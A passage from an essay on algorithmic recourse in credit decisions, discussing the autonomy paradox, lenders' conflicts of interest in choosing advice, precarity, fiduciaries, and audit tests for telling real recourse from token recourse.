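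Barocas and colleagues also question treating a decision as separate from the rest of a person's life. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current job just to lengthen their employment record. A higher income, though, would help them in many ways besides getting a loan, so it may be worth pursuing even if another route to approval takes less effort.

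The remaining assumption is that the model stays the same, responds consistently to changes and gives a simple yes or no. But a model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who is advised to reach four years, but reapplies after five, would then have passed the favoured range. And lenders decide what interest to charge as well as whether to lend.

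### The autonomy paradox and the lender's power

To give better advice, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans. Explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, but the lender has to either guess what is good for applicants or intrude on their privacy to find out. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. If lenders gathered this information from social media, people might start choosing or hiding friendships for the sake of their credit.

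Sharing private information doesn't always reduce autonomy. Barocas and colleagues point out that people tell their lawyers very private things and let them make important decisions, and hardly anyone regards this as a loss of autonomy. But lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders have no such duty to applicants. Budde and colleagues' proposal to ask applicants which features they can change is less intrusive than searching for the answer online, but it still lets the lender decide how to use the information.

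A lender that chooses which changes to recommend could choose the ones that earn it more interest. Suppose an applicant could get a $10,000 loan at 18% by earning $200 more a month, or at 9% by paying off a credit card. If the applicant repays the loan in full after a year, the interest is $1,800 at the higher rate and $900 at the lower one. A lender that recommends only the increase in income gives correct advice but earns twice as much interest, and the applicant may think 18% is the only rate available.

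Payments from third parties could create the same problem. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* argues that making money from explanations could encourage companies to provide them more widely, but could also conflict with the legal and ethical reasons for having them. If a college paid a lender to recommend its courses, the lender would have a reason to send more advice, but also to recommend a course to someone who only needed to pay off a credit card.

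Barocas and colleagues want organisations, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate explanations. If the disclosure included how a lender chooses the interest rate, it would reveal when the lender recommends changes that steer applicants towards the loans that earn it the most. Giving applicants many options or letting them explore the model would weaken the lender's control further, but companies that want to protect their models are unlikely to allow much exploration.

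### Does recourse distract from precarity?

A more fundamental objection is that recourse treats the symptoms of precarity, a condition in which a small shock can leave someone without a job, home or health care. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite surveys from about a decade ago in which only 41% of American adults could have covered an unexpected $500 expense from their existing finances, and 46% could not have covered $400 without borrowing or selling something. If fewer people lived like this, a refusal would do less damage and fewer people would need recourse.

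People also find advice harder to follow when their finances are insecure. Mario needs to free up $500 a month, and a single car repair could undo a month's progress. Disadvantaged people probably receive more refusals and have less time, energy, money and social connections to deal with them. Barrainkua and colleagues give the example of retaking an admission test, which is easier for a student who can afford preparation, tutoring and several attempts than for one with little money or time.

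Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that nobody has to choose between reducing precarity and providing recourse, since academics concerned with justice can work on both. This is convincing about academics, but less so about a government with a limited budget or a lender that has just introduced flipsets and sees no need for further changes.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also reply that recourse already exists and that privileged people have most of it. A wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. A powerful person can use private contacts to get an unqualified son into a prestigious university on a sham athletic scholarship. Someone with good connections can call in favours to get a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say they want to improve the distribution of an existing good, not introduce a new one.

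This is a strong answer to the charge that recourse is an invention that burdens the poor. But in all three examples, somebody else does most of the work or makes an exception, whereas people given a flipset have to change their own lives, so giving everybody a flipset wouldn't give them what the wealthy have. Some of what the wealthy have shouldn't be extended to everyone anyway, since the sham scholarship takes a place from another student. The lawyer is the better model because more people can be given legal help without corrupting the decision.

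Organisations and governments could also take on some of the effort. Ganesh and colleagues want lenders to share the work of keeping advice valid, because robust advice usually means more work for the applicant and none for the lender, which can still choose any acceptable model.

Budde and colleagues suggest combining recourse with public support for people who have no usable option. They warn that this would give applicants a reason to exaggerate their limits, and that spending public money this way requires political debate. Such support addresses the precarity objection more directly than better advice does, because it can help people who could otherwise do nothing.

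### Acting for someone else

The formal definition of recourse considers only actions that the refused person can take. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this unreasonably individualistic and would give a role to fiduciaries, people with a duty to act in another person's interests. A fiduciary could be a relative, someone with power of attorney, or a representative whom a court or other body appoints. The proposal is meant for children, elderly and disabled people, undocumented people, people with little education and others who may struggle to act for themselves.

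They suggest that the formula could then use the fiduciary's costs instead of the refused person's. The hospital patient in the earlier example might need weeks to dispute the insurer's decision, while a sister could do it in an afternoon. The substitution works well for appeals, paperwork and negotiation, but less well for changes to the person's own life, since Mario's sister can't get a degree for him. Using her costs for everything would make recourse look easier than it is.

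Fiduciaries also won't reduce inequality much if only people with capable relatives have them. The lawyer who deals with the parking ticket is already a fiduciary for those who can pay. People without money or family need fiduciaries whom a public body appoints and pays, such as the free caseworkers that Vredenburgh and Huang and Grote propose.

Barocas and colleagues consider placing a fiduciary duty on the organisation that gives the explanation, because applicants may be unable to work out a sensible plan from a partial explanation and the organisation may have its own interests in what they do. The duty would stop a lender from recommending the 18% loan for its higher profit. But company officers already have a fiduciary duty to shareholders, and a lender that was completely loyal to its applicants would sometimes have to send them to a cheaper competitor. An independent representative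 would avoid this conflict but would need access to the model to check the lender's advice.

### Telling real recourse from token recourse

Each of these objections suggests something that a regulator or outside researcher could check:

| Objection | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The path doesn't deliver | Follow people who make the recommended changes until their next decision | Many are refused again, or many more in one group than in another |
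| The path hides discrimination | Change only the protected characteristics of refused applicants, separately and together | Some refusals become approvals |
| The changes are too hard | Ask refused people what they could change, then count how many still have an option below the ceiling | Few do, or far fewer in one group |
| Advice replaces review | Have independent reviewers check a random sample of refusals before and after the organisation introduces advice | Appeals fall but the share of wrongful refusals doesn't |
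| The organisation picks convenient explanations | Make it register its selection rule and settings in advance, then rerun them on every refusal | The rule would have put a different explanation first |
| Recourse burdens people with the least time and money | Offer a random half of refused applicants free help from a representative | Help makes a large difference, especially for poorer applicants |

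The discrimination test can miss indirect effects. Huang and Grote note that a postcode can stand in for race in a segregated area, so a model may give an applicant the same result when their recorded race is changed and still disadvantage people because of where they live. Auditors would have to test such features as well, and the organisation would have to show why it needs them.

The follow-up test comes closest to Barocas and colleagues' recommendation to study the paths that earlier applicants took to approval. A lender could do well on the test by advising only people almost certain to succeed. Suppose it refuses 1,000 people and sends flipsets to the 50 nearest the boundary. If 45 of them make the changes and 43 then get loans, the lender can report a success rate of 96%, although only 4.3% of the people it refused got a loan this way.
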